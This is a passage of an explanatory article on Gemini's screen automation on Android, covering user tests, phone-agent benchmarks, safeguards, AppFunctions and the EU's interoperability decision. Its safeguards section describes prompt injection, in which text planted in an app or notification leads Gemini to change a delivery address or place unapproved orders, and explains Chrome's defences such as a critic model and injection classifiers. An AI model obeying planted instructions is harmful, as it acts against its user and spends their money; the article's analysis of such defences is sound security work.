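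Part of the delay came from Gemini struggling to find a side of greens that Johnson could see on the screen. The menu listed chicken in half portions, and Gemini worked out that she needed two. It made a couple of mistakes but corrected them without her help.

Johnson then put a flight to San Francisco in her calendar and made a vaguer request, asking Gemini to schedule an Uber that would get her to the airport in time. Gemini needed some help to find the flight, possibly because it was looking for the details in her email. It then suggested leaving at 11:30 or 11:45 for a 1:45 pm departure, which was sensible because she lives near the airport. After she confirmed a time, it set up the ride in about three minutes. Uber uses the word "reserve" instead of "schedule", and Johnson thought older voice assistants would have had trouble with that kind of difference.

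A couple of her tasks failed, usually within the first minute or two. In one case the app needed permission to use her location, and in another the app was still set to a delivery address in Nevada, where she had last used it. Gemini was poor at explaining what had gone wrong, so she had to find the problem herself before restarting the task. When Gemini did finish an order, she rarely had to correct it.

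Tom's Guide's *I just asked Gemini on the Galaxy S26 to order Dunkin' Donuts* (2026) describes a simpler DoorDash order for a large coffee with skim milk and banana syrup, and a glazed doughnut. Gemini got it right from a single voice command in about two and a half minutes. The tester thought he could have done it himself in under 30 seconds.

In November, Singh asked Gemini on his Pixel 10 to look up Uber rides to the airport and say whether prices were unusually high. Gemini reported the price for each type of vehicle and found no surge pricing. It also filled his Blinkit cart and repeated a Zomato coffee order from a few weeks earlier, though these tasks took "a bit of back-and-forth".

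These trials give little evidence of whether Gemini has become faster or more reliable. Singh used mostly different apps from Johnson, in a different country, and a handful of successful orders can't show whether the failure rate has fallen. A fair comparison would repeat the same orders many times on the old and new versions. Without one, it is difficult to check Brooks's statement in May that Google had spent months tuning the feature.

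### Benchmarks for phone agents

Researchers compare phone agents by giving them the same tasks. One widely used benchmark, AndroidWorld, has 116. The agent operates working apps, and a program then checks whether the apps ended up in the right state. If the task were to add an appointment, for instance, the program could look for it in the calendar's stored data. This kind of check needs access to an app's internal data, which companies like Uber don't give to outsiders.

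*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on real phones, with 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps. The tasks include ordering a car, shopping, editing video and using social media. Many of the most used apps are Chinese. Some instructions are precise, while others are as loose as "play something funny".

For each task, the researchers wrote down what the agent had to do, how good any text or other output had to be, and what it must not do. An AI model then judged each run from all its screenshots, because the last one may not contain the evidence. For example, if the task was to find the cheapest option, the prices may have appeared only halfway through.

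The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 62.0% of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 58.6%. Flash completed 69.4% of tasks with up to two constraints, such as a particular size or price, but 58.0% of those with three or more. On the 78 tasks most like Google's feature, which included purchases and bookings, Pro completed 64.1% and Flash 59.0%. The difference is only four tasks, and each model attempted each task only once.

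The judge was itself a Gemini model. Sui and colleagues checked 879 runs from all the agents by hand and found that the judge had rejected 25 of the 213 successful runs and accepted 86 of the 666 failures. If its error rates were the same for Gemini 3 Flash, the errors would nearly cancel out, and the true score would be about 65%. Weak agents fail much more often, so the judge's errors would inflate their scores.

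These results are a rough guide to what Gemini could do in the spring, when task automation also ran on Gemini 3, though Google may have tuned it for the supported apps. Today's newer models would probably score higher than 62%. Sui and colleagues give no human success rate for comparison.

An agent that scores high on AndroidWorld may not be able to handle commercial apps. The table compares four agents that work through the screen. The AndroidWorld and MobileWorld figures come from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026). MobileWorld is a newer and harder benchmark with more tasks that span several apps.

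| Agent | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.3% | 43.2% | 21.6% |
| Step-GUI-8B | 67.7% | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Seed1.8 | – | 52.1% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 62.0% |

GUI-Owl and Step-GUI are specialised models trained to operate screens. They score almost the same on AndroidWorld, but GUI-Owl scores much higher on MobileWorld and lower on AndroidDaily. The tests used different set-ups, and Sui and colleagues ran a version of GUI-Owl that reasons before acting. Small differences in score therefore mean little, but a fall from 69% to 22% is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

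Even AndroidDaily leaves out some of what made Johnson's tests difficult. The researchers signed in to accounts and put each app in the required state before the agent started, which would have prevented problems like her missing location permission and old Nevada address. They also kept agents from making final payments. A person watched each run but could not influence the agent's decisions, so the agent had nobody to ask about an ambiguous request. Gemini can ask the user, as it did when it offered Johnson two departure times. Agents attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how well they cope when a live app's stock or prices change between attempts.

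*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticises tests that check only the final result because they give a smooth run and an erratic one the same score. Johnson's dinner task would pass such a test despite the agent's wrong turns. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which covers 19 agents, keeps the pass-or-fail score but also compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number in a human's solution.

### How small errors add up

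Ordering something in an app takes many small steps, so an agent can get nearly every step right and still fail to complete many orders. Suppose an order takes 30 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and the agent never repairs an error. The chance that all 30 steps succeed is 0.98 to the 30th power, or about 55%. At 99% per step, it is about 74%. To complete 95% of these orders, the agent would have to get about 99.8% of the steps right.

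Real agents can do better because they check the screen after each action and can undo some mistakes. If the 98% agent corrected half of its errors, only 1% of its steps would leave an uncorrected error, and it would complete about 74% of the orders. If it corrected nine errors in ten, it would complete about 94%. Improving an agent's ability to recover can therefore help as much as making it more accurate.

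Sui and colleagues found that recovery from interruptions explained much of the gap between the general-purpose models and the specialised ones. Pop-ups, slow pages and unexpected screens interrupted all the agents. The strongest general models more often went back or made a new plan, while the specialised models tended to continue along the wrong path or repeat the same few actions until they ran out of steps. Gemini recovered from a small interruption in Siddiqui's Zomato order when it exited the dark mode screen.

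A tap that opens the wrong page is much easier to notice than one that adds the wrong dish to a cart, because the wrong page will probably look wrong in the next screenshot, while a cart with the wrong dish looks much as expected. In the AndroidDaily tests, one agent had to choose pizza on a screen that had none, and it tapped scrambled eggs with tomatoes. When asked an ordinary question about the same picture, the model correctly answered that there was no pizza. The researchers suspect that the extra instructions and action history an agent has to process can interfere with how well it reads a picture.

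People miss this kind of error too. Sui and colleagues asked five non-experts to judge 100 runs chosen because they were hard to assess. Without written criteria, each person agreed with the expert verdict only 49–60% of the time. With the criteria, agreement rose to 56–67%. Checking your own dinner order is easier, but a quick look at the cart won't catch every error.

The calculation also treats every step as equally hard and every error as independent. Tapping a large search box is easier than choosing between two similar cartons of milk. An agent that has misread a menu may misread it the same way when it tries again, so a second attempt helps less than it would if errors were independent.

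### Does it matter that a person is faster?

Gemini took five times as long to order a doughnut as the Tom's Guide tester would have taken himself. 9to5Google reported in a hands-on in March that Gemini wasn't really faster at filling a cart, but could do it in the background after a single voice command. Johnson pointed out that it also keeps working when nobody is looking at the phone, so a traveller can use the time to check for a passport. The extra two minutes of ordering made little difference to the Tom's Guide tester, since the doughnut arrived 24 minutes later.

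This is a good reply when the user isn't in a hurry, because the attention a task takes then matters more than how long it runs. But the user still has to make the request, answer any questions, check the cart and pay. For an order that takes 30 seconds by hand, those steps could use up most of the time saved. Johnson's airport ride is a better use of the feature, because Gemini also looked up the flight and worked out when to leave.

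Agents tend to do worse on longer tasks, where they could save users the most effort. In the AndroidDaily tests, Gemini 3 Pro completed 63.0% of tasks that needed at most one app but only 41.9% of those that needed two or more. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell only from 62.7% to 59.5%. Sui and colleagues attributed Pro's larger drop to its slowness. It averaged 30 seconds per step and often hit the 40-minute limit on long tasks.

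Slowness can also cause mistakes. In one run, an agent correctly chose a cinema from a list, but before its tap reached the phone, the app inserted new text, the list moved down, and the tap opened something else. After a mistake like this, the agent has to navigate back, which takes more time. Someone who can tap within a second of looking at the screen will rarely have this problem.

Even Flash averaged 14.7 seconds per step. At that speed, a 30-step order would take more than seven minutes. Johnson's dinner order took long enough for about 37 steps, but the doughnut order took only long enough for ten. That seems too few for a search, a coffee with several options and a doughnut, so Google's own version is probably faster than the benchmark set-up.

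Running in the background helps only if Gemini can work unattended for a while. The failures in Johnson's tests came early and needed her attention, so someone who started an order and immediately put the phone away might return to find that Gemini had made no progress. She thought it was still better to book a taxi by hand when it was needed immediately. Google advises against using screen automation in emergencies because Gemini can make mistakes, and its slowness is another good reason not to.

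For people who find a touchscreen difficult to use, the comparison with a 30-second order may not apply. Sui and colleagues mention hands-free access as one of the promised benefits of phone agents. Ordering slowly by voice may be much better for these people than needing help to order quickly by hand, provided they can also manage the final check and payment.

Johnson thought much of the slowness came from making an AI use screens designed for people. An agent doesn't need food photos or discount ads, and a plain database would suit it better. She called screen automation a stopgap until more developers adopt AppFunctions or the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software.

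*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* gives this idea some support. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 controlled Android by typing commands instead of looking at the screen. It completed 71.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, slightly more than GUI-Owl, and 51.9% of those in MobileWorld, compared with 43.2% for GUI-Owl. But the two agents used different models, so Claude may have scored higher because it was the better model. Thirteen of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks needed the screen. Claude also sent its commands through a developer tool, and an ordinary shopping app doesn't accept commands for its features unless its maker adds a way to do so.

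## Safeguards against mistakes and malicious instructions

When Gemini operates an app, it can misunderstand the request or the screen, or follow a malicious instruction that somebody has planted where it will read it. On its help page for screen automation, Google gives the examples of Gemini failing to add an item to a cart and changing the user's delivery address because of a malicious instruction inside the app.

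Security researchers call planting malicious instructions prompt injection. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Chrome prepares to deploy AI ‘agents’* traces the problem to the untrusted material an agent has to read while carrying out a request. A language model takes in that material along with the request and can't reliably tell what it should obey from what it should only read. The planted text may be in a website, email, document or app, and the user may not be able to see it.

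A safeguard against mistakes may do nothing about malicious instructions, and vice versa. Most mistakes are harmless accidents that show up in the cart, whereas an attacker chooses the harm and can keep trying. But Google lists orders placed without the user's approval under both dangers, so someone who finds an unexpected purchase may not know which one caused it.

In May, Google grouped its safeguards under three principles: explicit user control, comprehensive data protection and operational transparency. The data protection principle mostly concerns how Google protects stored and processed data, but it also includes Google's plans against prompt injection. The other two cover what Gemini may do and how much of its activity the user can see.

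### Limits on what Gemini may do

Gemini starts a task only when the user tells it to. This prevents it from shopping unprompted but offers little protection once a task has begun. Even an ordinary grocery order requires Gemini to read many screens, and it could misread any of them or encounter an instruction planted by an attacker.

The permission settings keep Gemini out of apps the user hasn't approved, which limits the damage from mistakes and malicious instructions. However, permission to operate a grocery app covers changing the address as well as adding milk. Choosing "Always allow" also removes a pop-up that might have alerted the user when Gemini tried to use an app unrelated to the task.

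Google has also designed Gemini to stay within the apps and actions relevant to the task. This helps mainly against prompt injection, since text in a shopping app shouldn't be able to make Gemini open the user's email. It does little to prevent mistakes within the right app, such as ordering the wrong milk. Even for stopping attackers, it is hard to define which actions are relevant. Google suggests the request "Order groceries to my mom's house", for which Gemini may well have to change the delivery address, so a rule that blocked every address change would also block legitimate orders.

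Gemini should also refuse prohibited tasks, such as those that violate Google's policy on generative AI. This mostly guards against misuse by the person using the phone. It could also stop a planted instruction that asks for something forbidden, but not one that asks for a permitted task, such as ordering twenty cartons of milk.

### Confirmations and "take control"

Gemini should ask for confirmation before it sends a message to a driver or changes a delivery address. For passwords, payments and new accounts, it may instead pause and ask the user to "take control" and complete the step.

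These are probably the most useful safeguards, because they work whatever the cause of the problem. The user can catch wrong items in the cart before paying, whether Gemini misread the menu or followed a planted instruction.

These safeguards can still fail if Gemini doesn't recognise that it has reached a step that needs confirmation. Google's wording allows for this, saying that Gemini "may pause" and "aims to ask", and that it is "designed" to require confirmation before purchases. An app that lets customers repeat an order with one tap could be difficult, because there may be no payment page to show that the next tap spends money.

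The user can also approve something without reading it properly. In the AndroidDaily study, non-experts often misjudged whether an agent had done its task, even with written criteria. More frequent confirmation requests wouldn't necessarily help, since people get used to tapping "yes". Google already lists asking the user to take over unnecessarily as one of Gemini's possible mistakes.

### Watching, and checking afterwards

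The live view and the notification can help the user catch both mistakes and malicious instructions, but only if the user is paying attention. The notification, which the user can't dismiss during a task, shows that Gemini is working but not whether it is doing the right thing. A user watching the live view could spot the wrong carton going into the cart. A hidden instruction would be harder to notice, because the first visible sign might be Gemini's response to it.

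In May, Google promised that Android's Privacy Dashboard would "soon" show which assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used. Users could check this history only afterward, to see whether Gemini had opened an app it had no reason to open, and it wouldn't show mistakes made within the right app, such as a wrong quantity.

### Which of the promised controls have arrived

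Google promised several controls for later in 2026, some in its May privacy post and one a week later at Google I/O. The activity history is the only one that has clearly reached customers, and only on Samsung phones.

| Control | Google's timing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity history for AI assistants | "Soon" | On Galaxy phones with One UI 9; unclear on Pixels |
| Switch for allowing automation app by app | "Later this year" | No public sign of release |
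| New Android safeguards against prompt injection | No date | No public sign of release |
| Android Halo, a status-bar indicator for agents | "Later this year" | Not out on 31 August; release since then unconfirmed |

Samsung included the history in One UI 9, its version of Android 17, which came out on the new foldables on 22 July. Android Authority's *Samsung launches One UI 9 stable* (2026) noted that Galaxy S26 owners had to wait. Google had promised only a 24-hour view, but Samsung's *How to use AI assistant activity feature in Galaxy devices* (2026) also describes a seven-day view and details of each logged task. The examples all involve Samsung's own apps, such as a reminder that Gemini adds to Samsung Reminder. The instructions say the history covers automated actions "across your device", so it may include a DoorDash order, but Samsung doesn't show one.

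Availability on Pixels is less clear. 9to5Google said Google introduced the assistant activity monitor in Android 17, and found that a later beta had renamed it. But on 31 August, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported that the overhauled Privacy Dashboard wasn't out yet. Google may have released a basic monitor first and planned to release the larger redesign later, or the monitor may have existed only in test versions.

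Android Authority found a new settings page called "Agents", for listing agents that can read information or take actions in apps, but it was empty on the writer's phone. The finished version of that Android update began reaching Pixels on 10 November, but *November Pixel Drop status* (Sharma, 2026) found a week later that many owners were still waiting for it. Google was also switching on features separately from the update, so a Pixel with the new software might still lack some of them.

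Android Halo could make supervision easier. *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Samat described it as a fixed place in the status bar where Gemini or another agent can give updates and ask for input. The current notification already shows that Gemini is busy, so Halo would be more useful if it made Gemini's questions hard to miss.

The lack of an app-by-app switch may matter less than it seems, since Singh got a permission pop-up for each new app. A settings page would still be a better place to review and withdraw those permissions. The gap in safeguards against prompt injection is more serious, because users can do little to protect themselves.

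### The defences in Chrome

Google compared its planned Android safeguards to those in Chrome's auto browse but did not describe the Android ones. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains the Chrome design in some detail.

The model that plans each action has to read web pages, and Parker accepts that this makes it "inherently vulnerable". Google trains it on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting, which directs the model to favour the user's instructions over anything on the page. Google designed the rest of the system on the assumption that these defences will sometimes fail.

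A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action serves the user's goal before Chrome carries it out. For example, if the user wants a T-shirt and the planning model proposes adding one to the cart, the critic receives a description of that action and approves or rejects it. If the critic rejects it, the planning model has to find another way, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user.

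The critic has no access to the page itself, so an attacker can't influence it directly with text there. But this also means it has less information. It should be able to reject a bank transfer during a T-shirt order, but it probably can't detect that the planning model has misread the size chart. It is therefore a better defence against prompt injection than against ordinary mistakes.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. In the full design, it keeps one list of sites that Gemini may read and another of sites where Gemini may also click and type. A separate component, which doesn't read untrusted pages either, decides which sites the task needs. If a shop's page contains an advert from an unrelated site, Chrome can leave the advert out of the model's input. The first version kept only the second list. Parker explained that it was hard to get the balance right before seeing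 how the limits affected real tasks.

Some of Chrome's checks are fixed rules that text on a web page cannot override. For example, Chrome compares a site's address with a list of sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones, and asks the user before the agent visits a listed site. Chrome also asks before signing in with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to the passwords.

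Other checks depend on a model's judgement. While the planning model works, a classifier examines every page for prompt injection. It can block actions that result from a suspected attack, though Parker acknowledges that the classifier "cannot flag everything". The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages, much as Gemini does in Android apps.

Google would have to adapt this design for Android. Chrome can hide an advert because it comes from a different web address than the page around it. In screen automation, the model gets a picture of the whole virtual window, with the shop's buttons, customer reviews and adverts mixed together.

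The critic would also be harder to adapt. In Google's version for developers, the planning model may propose a tap at a point on the screen. A critic can't judge that tap without knowing which button is there, and the button's label comes from the app. Google may have solved both problems, but it hasn't explained how.

### How often agents are misled

In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that planted text could mislead Gemini on Android. One case is enough reason to take the danger on phones seriously, but it can't show how often an attack would succeed.

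For Chrome, Google's automated systems create malicious test sites, and its engineers use the share of successful attacks to see whether a change has made the browser more or less safe. Parker doesn't give the success rates. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries. The completion rates in AndroidDaily show how agents handle ordinary tasks, not how they respond to an attacker.

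A planted instruction could be a problem even if it rarely works. In a hypothetical case where it works once in a thousand times and 100,000 agents read it, the attacker would get the result they wanted about 100 times. If Gemini chose the wrong milk in one order out of a thousand, the mistakes would be scattered and mostly minor. An error rate that is acceptable for shopping may therefore be too high for security.

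### Who is responsible for errors

On its help page, Google holds users responsible for "Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It also warns that the safeguards don't guarantee protection against every risk, and calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk". Yet Google promotes the feature as working in the background, and says on the same page that Gemini will continue even if users close the chat.

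As early as February, Android Authority found a warning in the code of a test version that users should supervise Gemini "closely". When the feature reached Pixels in March, Android Authority's *Gemini wants to help you book a cab* (2026) said that it worked in the background but that users would need to keep an eye on it. Someone who watched all nine minutes of Johnson's dinner order would have saved no time.

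Google has a reasonable case for its approach. Brooks emphasised that Gemini leaves the final confirmation to the user. If that works, the user can do something else and return for the decisions that matter. For a takeaway order, that means checking the cart before paying, which is a modest request. Google also tells people not to use the feature for tasks involving sensitive information, and to give Gemini only tasks they are comfortable with.

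But this depends on Gemini stopping at the right moments, which Google doesn't guarantee. A final check also comes too late for some errors, such as a wrong message that has already gone to a driver. Before the release, Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini wants to control Android apps for you* ruled out ever using the feature, partly because of the warnings in its code and the possibility that human reviewers would see screenshots. That seems too strict for ordering a coffee, but it is sensible for anything involving private information.

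Google's rule is easier to justify for mistakes than for prompt injection. A user can phrase a request more clearly and count the cartons in the cart, but can't be expected to find an instruction that an attacker has hidden. Google is in a much better position to prevent that harm because it trains the model, chooses the supported apps and builds the defences.

The help page states Google's position, but consumer law in some countries may differ. An unwanted order would come from the user's own phone and account, so the shop would have little reason to doubt that the customer had placed it. Google could accept responsibility for purchases caused by prompt injection but not for ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong milk. Users would then need a way to show which had happened, and a list of the assistants and apps active in the last 24 hours wouldn't be enough.

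## What app makers and rival assistants are allowed to do

Screen automation works without help from the company that made the app. AppFunctions give the company more control, because its developers decide which actions an assistant can call and write the code for each one.

### How AppFunctions work

Google's first public example used the photo app on Samsung phones. A Galaxy S26 owner can ask Gemini, "Show me pictures of my cat from Samsung Gallery," and the photos appear inside Gemini, as Google described in its February post for developers. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains the general process, which for this request would go roughly as follows:

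1. Samsung's developers mark a function in the Gallery app's code, such as a photo search, and describe it in ordinary language. The description covers what the function does, what the assistant has to supply (here, the words to search for) and what it will get back.
2. Google's developer tools turn the declarations into a file, which Android uses to add Gallery's functions to an index on the phone.
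3. Gemini looks up the available functions and their descriptions.
4. Gemini picks the function that fits the request, fills in "cat" and calls it. Gallery searches the photos and returns the results.

A function can take several pieces of information at once. In one of Google's examples, the user says, "Remind me to pick up my package at work today at 5 PM." The assistant calls a to-do app's function for creating a task and supplies a title, a time and a place. If the assistant leaves out something essential, the app can return an error that explains what is missing. An agent gets less help when it taps the wrong part of a screen. The assistant can still choose the wrong function or fill in the wrong time.

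Google compares AppFunctions to the Model Context Protocol. A company that uses the protocol normally has to run a server for assistants to call, but an AppFunction runs inside an app already on the phone, which suits a photo library stored there. Google promises only that the function itself runs locally, so the model that chooses the function may still run in the cloud.

Apple's App Intents, introduced in 2022, work on the same principle. An iPhone app declares actions that Siri can carry out, and the same actions can appear in Spotlight search and in Shortcuts, the app where people build their own automations. Developers can therefore get some benefit from App Intents even if their customers never use Siri.

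| | Screen automation | AppFunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer effort | None | Code, a description and testing for each action |
| Reliability | Many steps, any of which can go wrong | Usually one call per action |
| Control | The assistant decides how to use the app | The app maker decides which actions to offer |
| Coverage | Potentially anything on screen, in supported apps | Only the actions a developer has written |

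The reliability row is inferred from the design, as Google's documentation doesn't give success rates for either method. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* makes the same distinction about control, saying that developers are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, while the preinstalled assistant is in control with screen automation.

### Few apps have it so far

By May, Google had AppFunctions working with 25 apps across several phone brands. That was more than the six apps screen automation started with in March, but many of the 25 were probably the phone makers' own. In February, 9to5Google's *Google details MCP-like ‘AppFunctions’ that let Gemini use Android apps* reported that Gemini already used AppFunctions for calendars, notes and tasks in Google's apps and other manufacturers' default apps.

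The best-known outside app was KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service, which was using a private preview to test functions for sending messages and starting voice calls. Other developers could experiment on their own devices and register their interest in an early access programme.

In February, Google said it wanted to use Android 17 to bring both AppFunctions and screen automation to more users, developers and manufacturers. In May, the connection between AppFunctions and Gemini was still in private preview with trusted testers, according to Google. Screen automation expanded over the summer.

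By the end of November, Google had a developer preview of what it calls the Connected Apps Platform. Developers admitted to the preview can submit an app with AppFunctions and try it with Gemini. Only testers named by the developer can use the connection until Google's system lists the app as published. This is closer to a normal submission process than the old private preview was, but developers still need Google's approval to join.

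Many companies have instead linked their online services directly to Gemini. In August, *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services* (Lowe, 2026) announced connections to Ticketmaster, the website builder Wix and the British version of the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, among others. A company with a large online service may find this more useful than AppFunctions, because one connection can work on many kinds of device.

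### More orders, fewer visits

In May, Google offered app makers "high-intent traffic" without their having to write new code. Such traffic comes from customers who already know what they want, such as someone who asks Gemini for a latte. An app might gain orders from people who wouldn't have bothered to open it.

The same customers may spend less time looking at the app. EMARKETER's *Gemini Intelligence rewrites the rules of apps, attention, and discovery* warned that customers would no longer need to open apps, see product ads or encounter loyalty prompts, and that brands could be left merely fulfilling orders behind the scenes. Google itself told developers in its February post that success was shifting from getting people to open an app to completing their tasks.

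Uber has a lot to lose if people stop looking at its app. PYMNTS's *With 200 Million Monthly Users, Uber Readies for Autonomous Rides* described advertising, including sponsored listings, as one of Uber's highest-quality businesses. On Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy said that the ride app was also bringing in food delivery bookings at a rate of nearly $15 billion a year. Chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi talked about using AI to offer extras, such as a hot coffee waiting in a car booked to the airport, but someone who has Gemini book the car may never see the offer.

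Even so, Uber works with outside agents, including Gemini and those from Apple and OpenAI. Eberly's *Uber and Instacart Earnings Point to Agentic Commerce Growth* quotes Khosrowshahi as expecting most agent use to "come direct to us", through Uber's own AI features. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, was more guarded. It welcomed ChatGPT and Claude as extra channels but wanted to keep control of the customer experience and the data.

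DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, gave the most detailed argument for not worrying about AI agents. Restaurant Business' *Why DoorDash isn't afraid of AI shopping agents* reports that on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 he compared them to Order with Google, a discontinued service that let people order delivery from Google's search and maps. The service brought restaurants several times as much traffic as DoorDash could, but customers were much less likely to use it again. Xu said this was because orders can go wrong, with a late driver or a missing item, and customers return to the company that handles the whole job well. He expects agents to bring in new customers, much as search engines do.

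This is plausible for DoorDash, since Gemini has no couriers. But people who ordered through Google may have been more casual customers to begin with, which would also explain why fewer came back. The argument is weaker for a business that mainly helps people compare options, because an agent could do much of that itself. DoorDash could also still lose orders to Uber Eats if customers start asking for the cheapest teriyaki without naming an app.

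For now, screen automation leaves companies with more of the customer relationship than EMARKETER's warning implies. The order goes through the customer's own account, and the customer normally has to open the app to place it. Peers describes ordering paper towels through DoorDash this way in *Google's Gemini Steals a March on OpenAI*, and DoorDash can still show something else on the checkout page.

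With AppFunctions, users might not have to open the app at all. In its Samsung Gallery example, Google presented never having to leave Gemini as an advantage. Samsung doesn't need people to browse ads in its photo app, but a shop might need them to do so in its own app. A shop could write a function that fills the cart and then sends the customer to its own checkout, although that would be less convenient.

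### Can an app refuse screen automation?

Google's guide to Computer Control, the Android framework behind screen automation, describes no way for an app maker to opt out. The user gives permission, and the assistant's maker may limit which apps the assistant operates. So an app maker that objects seems to depend on Google to exclude its app.

The first companies probably did agree, since Google called them partners and Retail TouchPoints' *DoorDash, Uber Test Out True Agentic Ordering in Google Gemini* (2026) reported that Uber, DoorDash and others were taking part in early tests. It is less clear whether Google asked the makers of all 114 apps on its November list.

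A company may be able to stop Gemini from tapping through its app's screens by building a direct link to Gemini, because screen automation doesn't work on Connected Apps. Google doesn't present this as a way to opt out, and it wouldn't help a company that wants no agents at all. Android also lets apps block screenshots of sensitive pages, as many banking apps do. That might prevent Gemini from seeing those pages, but the guide doesn't cover this case.

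### What ChatGPT can't do on Android

Any app can call its own AppFunctions, but to find and call those of other apps it needs a special permission that Android grants only to "authorized system assistants". Similarly, only an assistant that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled can use screen automation. Someone who downloads ChatGPT from the Play Store can't let it operate the Uber app the way Gemini can.

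These rules don't reserve the features for Google, so a manufacturer could preinstall another company's assistant and give it access, much as Samsung built Perplexity's agent into some of its own apps. In practice, though, the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes the key features as "almost exclusively available to Gemini".

Rival assistants can still link to companies' online services. ChatGPT users can browse DoorDash in a chat, although in early 2026 they had to order in DoorDash's app. Such a link doesn't let ChatGPT see the phone's screen or use an app whose maker hasn't built a connection.

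### What the European Union decided

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that places duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to features controlled by Android. On 27 January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how this requirement applies to AI assistants. It published draft measures in April and adopted a binding decision on 16 July.

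Proceedings of this type specify what a company has to do, without judging whether it has broken the law. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that they can't lead to a fine. A company that ignored the resulting decision could face a separate investigation, which can lead to a fine.

The Commission argues in the rivals' favor that about 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices, and that an assistant without deep access to those devices can't match Gemini. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) adds that an assistant needs all of this access at once. A rival that could read the screen but not act on it, or act but not respond to its name, would still be at a disadvantage.

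The decision covers 11 features in four groups:

- **Starting the assistant.** Users will be able to call a rival by its own wake word, even with the screen off, or by a long press on the home button.
- **Context.** With the user's consent, rivals will get access to the screen, microphone and other sensors, and to data that apps have agreed to share. They could use this to build their own version of Proactive Assistance.
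- **Actions.** Google has to open AppFunctions, screen automation and control of system settings. Rivals will also be able to use several of Google's own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps.
- **Computing resources.** Rivals will get equal access to Gemini Nano, the right to run their own models on the phone, and the same ability as Google's apps to work in the background.

Google must provide all this free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. Most of it is due with Android 18, no later than 1 August 2027. Google has another year to enable several assistants to listen for their wake words at the same time.

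App makers may gain from this too, since they could write an AppFunction once and have several assistants use it. But the decision may not give them more control over screen automation. The Commission's summary describes AppFunctions as covering tasks that both "the apps and the user" have chosen to make available, while for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent.

### The dispute over security

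When the draft came out in April, Google called it an "unwarranted intervention" that would raise costs and weaken privacy and security, as The Star's *EU tells Google to open Android to AI rivals* (2026) reported. The Commission says in response to the cost objection that manufacturers won't have to add any hardware, such as the chip for wake words, to phones that lack it.

The Commission made some concessions to Google on security. The final decision allows Google to restrict five features, including AppFunctions and screen automation, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google or an independent body will certify the assistants. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the independent bodies, can revoke certificates and can suspend assistants if it has consistent evidence of harmful practices.

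Wolters Kluwer objects that this lets Google control its competitors' access. It also finds some of the criteria hard to check, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" against the main risks of AI agents. In an earlier decision about the iPhone, the Commission refused to let Apple choose which companies could benefit. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission probably regards AI agents as more dangerous than the accessories in that case.

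Google's security team still thinks the safeguards are too weak. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) object that the five restricted features don't include access to the microphone, camera and screen, so any app could request it. They also object that users must be able to bypass certification and let an uncertified app use even screen automation. They want Google to have the final say over certificates because prompt injection could make an insecure assistant act against its user.

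The bypass is probably their best point. Scammers already talk people through changing phone settings, and an app that can operate every other app would be very useful to them. The Commission's summary doesn't mention the bypass and relies on user consent, which a victim who trusts the scammer will give.

The other objections are less convincing. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn of "hidden" access to the microphone, but the Commission requires the same conditions for user consent and awareness that apply to Google. They also write that outside certifiers would work without any oversight by Google, which seems inconsistent with Google's power to approve the certifiers and revoke certificates. Prompt injection is a real danger, but since it affects Gemini too, it is a better reason to test every assistant than to let Google judge its rivals.

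Twelve outside experts signed the post. Several work for testing and certification companies, which could get business from stricter checks, though this doesn't make the experts wrong about the risks.

Apple (2026) took Google's side during the consultation and argued that the draft would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks", such as accidental recording by assistants listening for a wake word. Apple also had an interest in the outcome, because the same law covers the iPhone. According to MacRumors (2026), Apple later said that EU regulators wouldn't accept any of its proposals for introducing Siri AI in the EU, but the Commission said that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU standards and had asked for a blanket exemption instead.

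### Where the case stands

In September, Google challenged the Android decision and a separate decision on sharing search data at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, citing Bloomberg). An appeal doesn't suspend an EU decision unless the court orders it, so Google still has to prepare for the deadlines.

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027, the first deadline in the Android decision. It must start accepting applications on 1 May and assess each one within four weeks. A rival that applied on the first day could have its certificate by the end of May, but might have to wait until August for Google to open the features.

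## Rambler, the voice input that rewrites speech

Rambler writes what the user seems to have meant, unlike Gboard's older voice typing, which writes down each word the user says. Most reviewers like Rambler a lot, but it sometimes gets the meaning wrong, and it shows no text until the user has finished speaking.

### From sound to words

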